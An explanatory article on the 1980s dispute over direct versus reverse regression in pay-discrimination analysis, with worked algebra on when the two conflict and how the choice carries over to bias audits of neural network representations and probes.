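# Direct and reverse regression in audits of bias in neural representations

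## Regression, group gaps and what it means for a network to encode bias

Direct regression and reverse regression are two statistical methods for checking whether whoever sets people's salaries or scores favours one group over another. Direct regression compares the salaries of equally qualified people, while reverse regression compares the qualifications of people with equal salaries. Economists and statisticians argued over the two methods in the early 1980s in the context of pay discrimination by sex and race. Researchers who check neural networks for bias also have to choose between these methods, and they face a second choice that is easy to confuse with this one.

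Comparing the pay of equally qualified men and women often leads to a different conclusion from comparing the qualifications of men and women on the same pay. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) cites an analysis of 1976 faculty salaries at the University of Illinois, where men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications. We might therefore expect men to have published less than women on the same salary, but they had published about two more articles per five years. The first comparison suggests that the university underpaid women and the second suggests that it underpaid men, although both correctly summarize the same people.

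### Two lines through the same points

A regression predicts one quantity from others, and what it predicts is an average. rafalab's *Regression*, a textbook chapter, builds the idea up from family heights. To guess the height of a man whose father is 72 inches tall, collect the fathers of about that height and average their sons. Only eight fathers in that data set are exactly 72 inches tall, so an average over them alone would be shaky. Fitting one straight line to all the families gives a steadier answer. (The line matches the true averages when the two heights follow a joint normal distribution, and is an approximation otherwise.)

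The statistician Karl Pearson and his colleagues collected a larger set of heights in the early 1900s. Brown University's *A Brief History of Regression* reports 1,078 father-son pairs, with a correlation of 0.50. Fathers average 67.7 inches and sons 68.7. The line that predicts sons from fathers gives a height of 70.9 inches for the son of a 72-inch father. The line that predicts fathers from sons puts the fathers of 70.9-inch sons at about 68.8 inches, more than three inches short of 72.

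This is expected, because fathers of about average height are far more common than 72-inch fathers, and some of them have tall sons. Those sons make up a large share of the 70.9-inch sons, which lowers the average height of that group's fathers.

If we measure both heights in standard deviations from their averages, each line's slope equals the correlation, here 0.5. If the second line were the first one solved for the father's height, its slope would be 1/0.5 = 2. In any units, the two slopes multiply to the square of the correlation, while the slopes of a line and its inverse multiply to 1. So the two lines coincide only when the correlation is perfect. In rafalab's data the slopes are 0.46 and 0.41, and inverting the first would give about 2.2.

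### Holding something fixed

In a regression with more than one predictor, each coefficient compares cases that differ in one predictor but share the same values of the others. "Holding qualification fixed" refers only to this comparison and doesn't mean that anyone has intervened to fix qualification. *Interpreting Regressors*, a set of statistics notes, uses hurdlers to show how much this matters. If a regression includes both height and weight, a positive coefficient on height means that taller hurdlers do better than shorter hurdlers of the same weight. Taller hurdlers might still do worse on average, because tall people tend to weigh more.

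Discrimination studies rely on comparisons of this kind, and their conclusions can depend on which variable the analyst holds fixed. For example, an invented firm has sixteen employees, each with a qualification grade and a salary grade.

| Qualification | Salary | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
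| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Within each sex the correlation between qualification and salary is 0.5, and men average one grade higher on both.

Among people with a qualification of 2, the four women have salaries of 1, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1.75. The four men have salaries of 2, 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.25. The men earn half a grade more on average than equally qualified women.

We can instead hold salary fixed at 2. The four women on that salary have qualifications of 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the four men have 2, 2, 2 and 3. The men are on average half a grade more qualified than the women.

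This small example reproduces the Illinois puzzle, and it has the same source as the puzzle about heights. Qualification and salary are only loosely related, so people selected for a given value of one tend to lie closer to their own group's average on the other, and the men's average is higher on both. *A Regression Paradox for Linear Models* (Bengtsson and Ho, 2009) reports the same reversal in customer survey data and attributes it to the size of the shift between the groups relative to how well the model predicts, so it can appear even with no sampling error and a correctly specified model.

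The table isn't enough to tell whether the firm discriminates. That depends on why salary and qualification don't match, for instance on whether the employer knew things about these people that the grades don't reflect.

### Representations, scores, probes and audits

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Machine-learning researchers usually call this whole list the representation of the input at that layer, whether or not later layers use it. Neuroscientists can be stricter about the word. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, say that a pattern of brain activity represents something only if it serves to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

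A score is the number that a model assigns to a case, and many models compute it simply from the representation. One example is the reward model, a network that grades a language model's answers, typically after training on human preferences. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the network reads a question and an answer, and a linear layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the top-layer activations at the last token (the last unit of text). *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying such models, adds that the network rescales the activations just before it takes the sum.

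A linear probe is also a weighted sum of activations, but an auditor fits it after the network is trained, to predict some property of the input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the method to Alain and Bengio (2016). For text, it averages the weighted sum over all the tokens. Such work flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), as researchers asked whether they could extract properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations.

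A score and a probe can have exactly the same form and differ only in where their weights come from. The score's weights are part of the model and determine its output, whereas the auditor fits the probe's weights separately, which has no effect on the model. A probe that recovers gender therefore shows that gender is readable from the representation, but it does not show whether the score depends on gender.

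A bias audit checks whether a model treats groups differently in a way that merit doesn't explain. Some audits look only at outputs, a method long used to study human employers. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination*, describes a well-known example in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent more than 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomizing the names on otherwise equivalent résumés. White-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time and African-American-sounding names 6.45%. Like direct regression, this experiment compares groups at equal measured qualification, but the experimenters made the qualifications equal themselves instead of adjusting for them with a regression.

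Other audits examine a model's internal representations. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used 396,347 short biographies to measure how easily a probe could recover each person's gender from each layer of several language models. They count a model as biased at a layer if gender is markedly easier to recover there than from a network of the same design with random weights. In every model they tested, gender was easiest to recover at the final layer.

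This definition of bias is very different from the one in the pay dispute because it doesn't take qualifications into account. The data set lists each person's occupation, but the definition doesn't use it. A network could be biased by this definition and still give equal scores to equally qualified men and women, provided the score didn't depend on the part of the representation that encodes gender. It is harder for a network to give the groups different average scores without encoding gender, because a weighted-sum score that differs on average between the groups is itself a weak probe for group. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that methods for reducing bias sometimes lowered it in a model's outputs while making gender easier to recover from the representation, which is hard to explain if the two kinds of audit measure the same thing.

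### The two choices

Four letters keep the variables apart:

- x is measured qualification, meaning whatever the auditor can observe of the merit that ought to decide the outcome.
- y is the score, which in the pay dispute is the salary.
- z is the group, equal to 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other.
- h is the representation at a given layer.

Write E(y | x, z) for the average of y among cases that share the same x and z. Leaving out constants, the first choice is between these two regressions:

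Direct: E(y | x, z) = bx + az

Reverse: E(x | y, z) = cy + dz

Direct regression predicts score from qualification and group, and its group coefficient, a, is the score gap between groups at equal qualification. Reverse regression predicts qualification from score and group, and its group coefficient, d, is the qualification gap between groups at equal scores. When there are several qualifications, Goldberger first combines them into a single index, using the weights from the direct regression.

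Since a is in units of salary and d is in units of qualification, Goldberger solves the reverse equation for y to convert d into units of salary. This gives an implied premium a* = −d/c. In the invented firm, with z = 1 for men, a, c and d are all 0.5, so a* is −1. The firm appears to overpay men by half a salary grade under the direct regression and to underpay them by a full grade under the reverse regression.

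The two would agree if qualification and sex determined salary exactly. If y = bx + az for every employee, then x = (y − az)/b, and a* equals a. Hull (2015), in *14.662 Recitation 10*, a set of teaching slides on Goldberger's paper, attributes the expectation that they should agree in general to "a naïf", since qualification and sex never determine real salaries so exactly.

The second choice, whether to predict the representation h from the group z or z from h, arises only when the auditor looks inside the network. An encoding regression predicts h from z. Because a regression predicts averages and there are only two groups, its coefficient is the average representation of one group minus that of the other. A decoding regression predicts z from h, as a linear probe for gender does. Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution that the two names suggest that each is the inverse of the other. That assumption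 is unsafe when the relationship is noisy, as it was for fathers and sons.

| Regression | Predicts | From | What it gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | y | x and z | Score gap at equal qualification |
| Reverse | x | y and z | Qualification gap at equal scores |
| Encoding | h | z | Difference between the groups' average representations |
| Decoding | z | h | Weights for guessing group from activations |

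In the reverse regression that economists use in the pay dispute, group remains a predictor. The literal reverse of predicting wages from group is predicting group from wages, which makes group the outcome, as a decoding regression does. Summarizing the dispute as "regressing wages on group or the reverse" therefore confuses two different choices.

Even the description "wages on group" can mislead. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), an audit of language models in hiring, regresses the logarithm of the wage posted in a job advertisement on whether the model recommended a woman for the job. This tests whether the jobs for which the model picks women pay less, which is a reasonable question but neither of the economists' two. The regression looks direct because it has a wage on the left and a gender variable on the right, but the wage is a feature of the advertisement and the gender variable records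 the model's decision.

The word "reverse" has a separate meaning in the literature on probes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) calls decoding the forward direction. Its "reverse predictivity" uses an encoding regression to measure how much of the variation in a representation the property of interest predicts. The gap between the two directions can be large. In one simulation, the two quantities behind the input could be decoded almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights and about a hundred units, but in wide versions of that network they accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the representation.

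## The pay discrimination dispute of the early 1980s

During the 1970s direct regression became the usual way to look for pay discrimination, and economists ran it on national surveys and the records of single employers. According to Goldberger, it usually showed men earning more than women with the same measured qualifications, and white workers earning more than black workers. The method also entered American courts. *Title VII, Multiple Linear Regression Models, and the Courts* (1983), a law journal note on suits under the main federal statute against job discrimination, reports that two appeals courts had ruled against employees whose statistics did not adequately control for several variables.

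Around 1980 several researchers began to run the comparison the other way round. They got smaller gaps, and sometimes gaps in the opposite direction.

### Results that pointed both ways

The simplest example needs no regression at all. The economists Hashimoto and Kochin (1980) set out two tables from the 1960 US Census, covering men aged 25 and over. One gives median income at each level of schooling, and the other gives median years of schooling at each level of income. These are some of the entries that Goldberger reprints:

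| | White men | Non-white men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median income with 8 years of schooling | $3,981 | $2,900 |
| Median income with 4 years of high school | $5,529 | $3,735 |
| Median income with 4 or more years of college | $7,779 | $4,840 |
| Median schooling on $1,000–2,000 | 8.4 years | 6.5 years |
| Median schooling on $3,000–4,000 | 9.5 years | 8.7 years |
| Median schooling on $10,000 or more | 14.0 years | 12.8 years |

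White men had higher incomes at every level of schooling and more schooling at every level of income. Non-white men with at least four years of college had a lower median income than white men with one to three years of high school ($5,013), which looks like severe discrimination. Someone who saw only the schooling figures for each income level might instead conclude that white men needed more education than non-white men to reach the same income.

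Hashimoto and Kochin called this a "riddle" and explained it by errors in variables, meaning that years of schooling measure a worker's productivity imperfectly. Nobody fitted a line to the data, so the pattern can't come from fitting the wrong one, and a census covers too many men for chance to explain it.

The University of Illinois figures on salaries and publications have the same form. They come from Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who reanalysed a study of 119 men and 153 women on the faculty, matched by department. Birnbaum suggested that salary and publications are both imperfect measures of a professor's quality, and recommended running both regressions. He proposed that to demonstrate systematic sex discrimination, an analyst must show both that women earn less than equally qualified men and that women are more qualified than men on the same salary.

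Kamalich and Polachek (1982) applied reverse regression to 4,542 observations from the 1976 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a US household survey. Their direct regression predicted the logarithm of the wage from education, tenure with the employer, experience and group. They then ran a separate reverse regression for each of the three qualifications.

| | Men minus women | White minus black workers |
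| --- | --- | --- |
| Log wage at equal qualifications | 0.351 | 0.133 |
| Education at equal wages | −1.44 years | +1.46 years |
| Tenure at equal wages | +13.5 months | −8.1 months |
| Experience at equal wages | +3.2 years | −1.6 years |

The first row means that men earned about 42% more than women with the same qualifications, and white workers about 14% more than black workers. The other rows have mixed signs. Kamalich and Polachek considered this consistent with no discrimination, reasoning that a group's shortfall in one qualification could offset its strength in another. They concluded that "clear-cut discrimination" did not exist in the economy as a whole, and that there was some evidence of discrimination in favour of black workers.

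That conclusion is much weaker for sex than for race. When Goldberger combined the three qualifications into a single index, using rounded figures, the implied premium for men was still 0.26, or about 30%, while the implied premium for white workers reversed to −0.31.

The separate regressions are also hard to interpret as evidence about employers, because in five of the six cases the gap at equal wages has the same sign as the overall gap between the groups. For instance, men have more experience than women on the same wage, but they also have more experience than women in general.

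Cain (1984), in *The Economic Analysis of Labor Market Discrimination*, gives an example of how mixed signs could arise. Suppose that women on average do better on tests of verbal skill and manual dexterity, that men do better on tests of mathematics and physical strength, and that an employer values all four. Even if the employer ignores sex, women at a given wage will tend to have higher verbal and dexterity scores than men at that wage, and lower mathematics and strength scores. The signs then reflect each group's strengths and are not evidence for or against discrimination.

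Abowd, Abowd and Killingsworth (1983), who did not advocate reverse regression, used about thirty control variables and still found the reversal in some comparisons. Among federal employees, white men's log wages were 0.161 higher than those of equally qualified black men, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate) of 0.020. At equal wages, the white men's qualification index was 0.039 higher, with a standard error of 0.012. Both gaps are too large to attribute to chance. Outside the federal government, the wage gap was almost as large, at 0.142, but the qualification gap was only 0.009 and could easily be zero.

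### The Chicago bank

*Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination* (Conway and Roberts, 1983) was the study at the centre of the dispute. It used the 1976 salaries of employees at a Chicago bank. The direct regression predicted log salary from gender and six other variables: three for level of education, plus months of work before joining the bank, the square of seniority, and an interaction between prior work experience and age.

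The gender coefficient was 0.148, with a standard error of 0.036. If it is read as a pay premium, the bank paid men about 16% more than equally qualified women.

For the reverse regression, Conway and Roberts combined the six qualifications into a single index and predicted it from log salary and gender. The coefficient on log salary was 0.316 (standard error 0.028), and the coefficient on gender was −0.0097 (standard error 0.0202). Men were very slightly less qualified than women on the same salary, which Conway and Roberts described as "a near standoff". Dividing 0.0097 by 0.316 converts this gap into a log salary premium of 0.031, so the apparent overpayment of men falls from about 16% to about 3%.

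In the averages that Goldberger reconstructed, men's log salaries were 0.203 higher than women's, and their qualification index was 0.054 higher. The direct regression subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves about 0.148 unexplained.

The reverse regression predicts qualifications from salary. Within each sex, a log salary higher by 0.1 went with a qualification index higher by only about 0.03, because salary predicted qualifications only weakly. At that rate, the men's lead of 0.203 in log salary predicts a lead of 0.064 in the qualification index. Their actual lead was 0.054, only 0.010 less.

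The "standoff" is also less certain than it sounds. With the salary coefficient held at 0.316, the range two standard errors either side of −0.0097 converts to implied salary premiums from about −0.10 to 0.16, which includes the direct estimate of 0.148. The reverse regression detected no qualification gap at equal pay, but it was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

Few women worked in the jobs studied, and the sample included only 37. Goldberger gives the total sample as 274 employees in one place and 237 in another. Cain gives it as 274, which leaves 237 men, so Goldberger's smaller figure is probably the number of men. Goldberger complained that the bank's variables included a squared term and an interaction without the simple terms they were built from.

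### Two arguments for the reverse comparison

Conway and Roberts gave two reasons to take reverse regression seriously, one statistical and one ethical.

The statistical argument assumes that an employer knows things about its workers that a statistician does not. A bank setting a salary might consider how well someone did in earlier jobs, while the statistician sees only how long those jobs lasted. If men had done better in earlier jobs than women with the same measured qualifications, the gender coefficient would include pay for that difference in performance, and a bank that paid strictly on merit would appear to favour men. Roberts had argued in 1980 that almost every statistical study of discrimination faced this risk.

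A missing qualification produces this bias only if it affects pay and differs between men and women whose measured qualifications are the same. If men and women with equal schooling and experience had done equally well in earlier jobs, leaving out past performance would make salaries harder to predict but would not distort the gender coefficient. A bias in the direct regression also does not necessarily make the reverse regression right. Goldberger could find only one model of pay under which the reverse estimate would be correct.

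The ethical argument of Conway and Roberts, as Goldberger summarizes it, is that the reverse coefficients matter in their own right, whatever process produced the data. On this view, fairness means both that people with equal qualifications get equal salaries and that people on equal salaries have equal qualifications. A woman could complain that she earns less than a man with her record, or that she needed a better record than men who earn the same. Goldberger mentioned this rationale but set it aside, so his statistical criticisms don't answer it.

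Its weakness is that an employer often can't meet both standards. In the invented firm with sixteen employees, men were half a grade ahead of women in both comparisons. If the firm cut every man's salary by half a grade, it would remove the salary gap and widen the qualification gap to three quarters of a grade. To remove the qualification gap, the firm would have to raise men's pay until they earned a grade and a half more than equally qualified women. Anyone who thinks both aspects matter still has to say which should give way. (Researchers on algorithmic fairness later met a similar conflict between two standards, which they call separation and sufficiency.)

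By the same arithmetic, the firm would count as discriminating under Birnbaum's rule only if men earned over a grade and a half more than equally qualified women, on a scale from one to three. With the same group averages, the threshold would be even higher if salary and qualification were more weakly correlated. A rule that requires both regressions to agree can therefore clear an employer who pays men a large premium.

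### Why employers liked it

Goldberger noted that reverse regression, with its lower estimates, had "obvious attractions" for employers defending lawsuits, some of whom had already used it. He thought it also appealed to academics looking for dramatic results.

Reverse regression probably also appealed to employers because of how courts handled missing qualifications. An employer could object that the employees' regression omitted a qualification, but judges often wanted evidence. *Title VII, Multiple Linear Regression Models, and the Courts* describes a 1980 case against a Dallas bank, which argued that its black and female employees had less career motivation, creativity and supervisory ability. The court refused to accept this based on a "few social science articles".

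In another case, a union objected that the plaintiffs' regression ignored skills, willingness to travel and refusals of work. When the union included these factors in its own regression, the shortfall in minority workers' hours fell only from 109 a year to 79. One California court was less strict, and treated a regression as defective because it left out the quality of employees' education and experience.

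The law note recommended that courts accept an objection about a missing qualification only under three conditions. The group bringing the case must have less of that qualification, the employer's discrimination must not have affected the measure of it, and including it must change the result. Reverse regression avoided these conditions because it used the data already in the case and could produce a lower estimate without anyone naming or measuring the missing qualification.

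Kaye (1990), in *Improving Legal Statistics*, reports that Roberts consulted and testified for the employer in one of these disputes, Harris Bank in Chicago. A chapter Roberts and Conway published in 1986 used data from the proceeding without explicitly disclosing this role. Kaye allowed that a consultant can be objective, but pointed out that a client may control which information the consultant sees, and that consultants may be reluctant to publish conclusions that contradict their testimony. The bank in the 1983 article was also in Chicago and may well be the same one, although Goldberger doesn't name it.

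The case lasted about a decade. The Department of Labor's list of rulings, *ALJ, Secretarial, ARB, and Court Decisions on Complaints Brought by OFCCP*, places it under 1978. The list records a recommended decision on liability in December 1986 and a consent decree in January 1989.

### The replies

Michelson and Blattenberger were circulating a 36-page critique of Conway and Roberts's article by March 1983, two months after it appeared. Greene followed in June with *Reverse Regression, the Algebra of Discrimination*. In 1984 the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics*, which had published the article, ran a set of comments. The commentators included Greene, Michelson and Blattenberger (1984), in *Reverse Regression and Employment Discrimination*, and Miller (1984), in *Some Observations, a Suggestion, and Some Comments on the Conway-Roberts Article*. Ferber and Green (1984) discussed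 the ethical side in *What Kind of Fairness Is Fair?*. Conway and Roberts published a rejoinder.

The case for reverse regression assumes that employers pay for "true productivity", which the statistician can't observe, and that men have more of it than women with the same observable qualifications. Cain saw no reason to accept either assumption. Cain argued that employers can't observe true productivity either, so any systematic basis for the salaries they set must be something they can see. If a bank considers a qualification that the regression leaves out and that men have more of, the bank can name it and the court can examine it. Assuming from the outset that men remain more productive after adjustment prejudges "the very issue that is to be investigated".

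This argument is persuasive in a lawsuit, where the employer is present and has the records. It is less helpful for a national survey like the one Kamalich and Polachek used, because nobody can ask thousands of employers what they considered. Even within one firm, a manager's impression of someone's work can affect a salary without leaving a record that a court could put into a regression.

Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, tested reverse regression empirically, using a method that Goldberger had suggested. If the model that justifies reverse regression holds, each qualification that the analyst predicts from salary and group should imply the same premium, apart from sampling error.

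Green and Ferber obtained 11 different estimates from faculty salaries at a large university. These were statistically inconsistent with one another and differed from the combined-index estimate. Green and Ferber concluded that reverse regression did not give an unbiased measure of discrimination.

The result is strong evidence against using reverse regression to estimate the premium at that university. It doesn't show that the direct estimate was right, since important qualifications could still have been missing. It also doesn't refute the ethical argument, because someone who cares about the qualifications of equally paid people for their own sake doesn't need the 11 regressions to give the same premium. Goldberger's version of the test rejected the model for the panel survey but not for the Chicago bank.

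A National Research Council panel on statistical evidence in the courts reported in 1989 that there was still no "professional statistical consensus on the relevance and validity of reverse regression" (quoted in Kaye). Dempster (1988), in *Employment Discrimination and Statistical Science*, argued that any statistical estimate of discrimination needs adjusting with knowledge from outside the data. If so, an analyst can't choose between the regressions from the salary and qualification data alone.

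### What came after

Direct regression was still used in enforcement. In 2006 OFCCP, the US agency that enforces equal employment rules for federal contractors, adopted pay discrimination standards that relied on multiple regression to assess the combined effect of the legitimate factors behind pay.

In lecture notes from 2015, Williams describes direct and reverse regression as somewhat "out of style" among labour economists, because researchers can rarely find data on everything relevant to productivity. Many turned instead to experiments, such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study. Others looked for natural experiments or tested what theories of discrimination predict about wages and employment.

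In a later study that Williams singles out as very influential, Neal and Johnson (1996) still used a direct regression, but with a better measure of qualification. They compared the wages of black and white Americans in their late twenties, holding fixed their scores on a military aptitude test taken at 18 or younger. The scores accounted for about three quarters of the racial wage gap among men and nearly all of it among women.

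The test came before most of these people's working lives, so their later employers could not have influenced the scores. But teenagers who expect employers to discriminate may have less reason to acquire skills. Neal and Johnson looked for signs of this by checking whether higher scores raised wages less for black workers, and found no clear difference. Williams considers that check problematic because the scores partly reflect earlier decisions about how much to invest in learning.

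## When the two regressions disagree

Three numbers determine whether direct and reverse regression point the same way:

- m_x is the men's average qualification minus the women's.
- m_y is the men's average salary minus the women's.
- r is the correlation between qualification and salary within each sex.

Both gaps are in units of the standard deviation within each sex. If m_y is 0.5, for example, the men's average salary is half a standard deviation above the women's. To keep the algebra short, we assume that both sexes have the same spread and correlation, that straight lines fit both, and that r is positive, so better-qualified people tend to earn more.

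### The condition for a conflict

Take a man and a woman with the same qualification. Because men's average qualification is m_x higher, the woman stands m_x higher relative to other women than the man does relative to other men. Within each sex, an extra standard deviation of qualification goes with r extra standard deviations of salary. Her better standing therefore makes up r × m_x of the men's salary lead, and the direct coefficient is what remains:

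a = m_y − r m_x

The same reasoning for a man and a woman on the same salary gives the reverse coefficient:

d = m_x − r m_y

In Goldberger's general version, each group coefficient equals the gap in the outcome minus the slope times the gap in the predictor.

Men look overpaid when a is positive and underpaid when d is positive, so the regressions conflict when a and d have the same sign.

Suppose that men lead on both qualification and salary. Then a is positive when m_y/m_x is greater than r, and d is positive when m_y/m_x is less than 1/r. Both are positive when

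r < m_y/m_x < 1/r

The coefficients can't both be negative, because the ratio would have to be below r and above 1/r at once. So this range covers every conflict in which men lead on both.

The two regressions can conflict only if the better-paid group is also better qualified, at least on the qualifications the analyst can measure. If men are paid more on average but women are better qualified on average, a is positive and d is negative, so the regressions agree. They also agree if the sexes are equally qualified on average. In that case m_x = 0, so a is m_y and d is −r m_y, which have opposite signs. The implied premium, a* = −d/r, is then also m_y, so the two methods give the same estimate.

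### Worked cases

If r is 0.6, the regressions conflict when m_y/m_x is between 0.6 and about 1.67. In these three cases the men's lead in qualification is always half a standard deviation:

| m_x | m_y | m_y/m_x | a | d | a* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.35 | −0.58 |

When both gaps are 0.5, both coefficients are 0.2, so men look overpaid in the direct regression and underpaid in the reverse one. When the salary gap is 1, the direct coefficient is 0.7 and the reverse coefficient is −0.1, and men look overpaid in both regressions. When the salary gap is 0.25, men look underpaid in both.

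The two estimates can have the same sign and still be far apart. In all three cases, a is about 0.53 higher than a*. The difference is m_x(1/r − r), which doesn't depend on the salary gap. A larger salary gap raises both estimates equally, and the regressions agree once both are on the same side of zero.

The two regressions came close to conflicting for the Chicago bank that Conway and Roberts studied. Goldberger's figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between log salary and the qualification index within each sex, so the regressions conflict when the ratio is between 0.56 and 1.78. The bank's ratio was about 2.1. With the same salaries and slopes, the regressions would have conflicted if men's lead on the index had been 0.065 instead of 0.054.

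### Why noise makes conflicts more likely

Here noise means anything that stops qualification and salary from matching perfectly within a group, including luck, errors in the records, and unrecorded merit. More noise lowers r and widens the range of m_y/m_x in which the regressions conflict. That range is 0.9 to 1.11 at r = 0.9, and 0.3 to 3.33 at r = 0.3.

This happens because noise weakens both adjustments. If qualification predicts salary poorly, comparing equally qualified people removes little of the men's salary lead. Salary then predicts qualification equally poorly, so comparing equally paid people removes little of the men's qualification lead. The remaining salary lead makes men look overpaid, while the remaining qualification lead makes them look underpaid. With no noise, r is 1 and the range shrinks to the single point where the two gaps are equal. Both coefficients are zero there,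 so the regressions agree.

If better-qualified people earn more, it can seem impossible for the two regressions to conflict. Suppose Ann is as qualified as a certain man but earns less, while Beth earns the same as he does but is less qualified. Beth then earns more than Ann despite being less qualified, which suggests that qualifications lower women's pay.

The mistake is to treat Ann and Beth as individuals when each represents an average over a different selection of women. In the first case in the table, with the women's averages set to zero, consider a man whose qualification and salary are both 0.5. Women with his qualification have an average salary of 0.3, and women with his salary have an average qualification of 0.3. Ann is a point on the line that predicts salary from qualification, and Beth is a point on the line that predicts qualification from salary. The line joining them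 slopes downward, even though the correlation among women is +0.6.

### Both gaps can't close at once

The invented firm with sixteen employees could not close both of its gaps, and the formulas show when an employer could. For a to be zero, m_y must equal r m_x, and for d to be zero, m_x must equal r m_y. Substituting one into the other gives

m_y = r² m_y

This is true only if r is 1 or m_y is zero, and if m_y is zero then m_x must be too. So both coefficients can be zero only if the groups have the same averages on both salary and qualification, or if salary and qualification are perfectly correlated within each group and the two gaps are equal.

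The formulas also give the size of the remaining gap. If the employer removes the salary gap at equal qualification, a qualification gap of (1 − r²)m_x remains at equal salary, which is 0.32 standard deviations in the worked cases. Removing the qualification gap instead leaves men earning m_x(1/r − r) more than equally qualified women, or 0.53. (*The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) proves a similar result for three criteria of algorithmic fairness, when groups differ in prevalence and prediction is imperfect.)

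### A real feature of the data or a badly fitted line?

The algebra assumes that straight lines describe the data, so a conflict in real data might come from fitting the wrong curve. After finding the conflict in their customer survey, Bengtsson, Ho and Chen derived sufficient conditions for it in linear models with normally distributed variables, where a straight line is the correct form. They found that the conflict depends on the shift between the groups and the model's predictive power. For a single qualification, the range from r to 1/r expresses this dependence. Their simulations also produced the conflict in data that were not normally distributed.

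Racine and Rilstone (1995), in *The Reverse Regression Problem*, analysed Canadian data on wages and experience. They replaced the straight line with a curve shaped by the data and controlled for the effects of raising children. Both regressions then showed a gap favouring men, and Racine and Rilstone suggested that the paradox may simply be an artefact of misspecification.

That is a good reason to check the shape of the curve before interpreting a conflict, but it doesn't show that conflicts in general are artefacts. Controlling for childrearing can change the group gaps as well as the fit, and either change could move a data set out of the range. The 1960 census tables showed the conflict in comparisons of white and non-white men, without anyone fitting a line.

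The algebra also assumes that an extra unit of qualification goes with the same rise in salary for both groups. Direct and reverse regression can disagree under this assumption, but if it fails, even direct comparisons can disagree with each other. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) studies this problem in the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits a pay gap into a part that qualifications explain and a part that they don't. The unexplained part can change sign depending on which group's returns to qualifications the analyst uses. The paper proves that this can't happen if the group with higher baseline pay also gets higher returns, and offers that as one reason such reversals were rare in its US data.

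### How this differs from Simpson's paradox

People often classify the pay puzzle as an example of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox as an association in a population that emerges, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into subpopulations.

The best-known example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted a higher proportion of men than women overall, but researchers could not detect a bias towards men in any department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Both comparisons use admission as the outcome and differ only in whether the analyst holds department fixed. In the pay dispute, both regressions hold something fixed, but they use different variables as the outcome.

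Suppose again that men lead on both salary and qualification. Simpson's paradox occurs in the direct regression if men earn less on average than equally qualified women, which happens when m_y/m_x is below r. It occurs in the reverse regression if men are less qualified on average than equally paid women, which happens when m_y/m_x is above 1/r. Between r and 1/r, the regressions conflict and neither lead reverses.

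When one group is ahead on both salary and qualifications, the two regressions agree about who is favoured only if one of them shows a Simpson's reversal. In the second worked case, men are 0.5 standard deviations more qualified than women overall but 0.1 less qualified than women on the same salary. Someone who expects the regressions to agree in this situation is therefore expecting a reversal, perhaps without realizing it.

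Without noise (r = 1), the two regressions can't conflict, but Simpson's paradox can still occur. For instance, if men lead on average by 0.5 on qualification and 0.25 on salary, they earn 0.25 less than equally qualified women.

The literature doesn't always separate disagreement between direct and reverse regression from Simpson's paradox. Bengtsson and Ho describe a geometric connection between the two, and *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) cites their paper as a source of sufficient conditions for the paradox itself.

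### Pearl's causal reading

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, discussed the pay dispute alongside the Berkeley case in a 1996 lecture, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*. He argued that conclusions are extremely sensitive to which variables the analyst holds constant.

Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, argued that direct regression is the right one for proving discrimination. He starts from a causal diagram in which sex affects qualification, qualification affects salary, and sex also affects salary directly. If the diagram is correct and complete, the direct coefficient a equals the direct effect of sex on salary, which is the true premium, alpha. Pearl identifies this effect with "the court's definition of discrimination", meaning the difference that sex would make if qualification had been the same.

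The reverse coefficient mixes this premium with the qualification gap. In the same model the salary gap m_y is alpha + r m_x, and substituting this into the formula for d gives

d = (1 − r²)m_x − r alpha

If an employer pays no premium and men are better qualified on average, d is positive and men look underpaid. An employer who favours men will still appear to underpay them unless the premium exceeds m_x(1/r − r). With a qualification gap m_x of 0.5 and a correlation r of 0.6, reverse regression would miss any premium below 0.53 standard deviations of salary.

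Pearl's numerical example doesn't show the two regressions disagreeing. Its reverse coefficient is negative, but because men are coded as 1, the negative sign means that men are less qualified than equally paid women, so the regressions agree. The example also implies correlations of 0.88 between sex and salary, 0.88 between qualification and salary, and 0.1 between sex and qualification, which can't all hold at once. Neither error affects his argument about the direct coefficient.

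Pearl thinks reverse regression appeals to people because it fits a different causal story, in which the employer looks at the job's salary and the applicant's sex, and then decides what qualification to demand. He accepts that reverse regression would be appropriate if this story were plausible, but says the diagram would then have to place qualification after salary. The story is more plausible for a post with a fixed advertised salary, where the employer chooses whom to hire but not what to pay.

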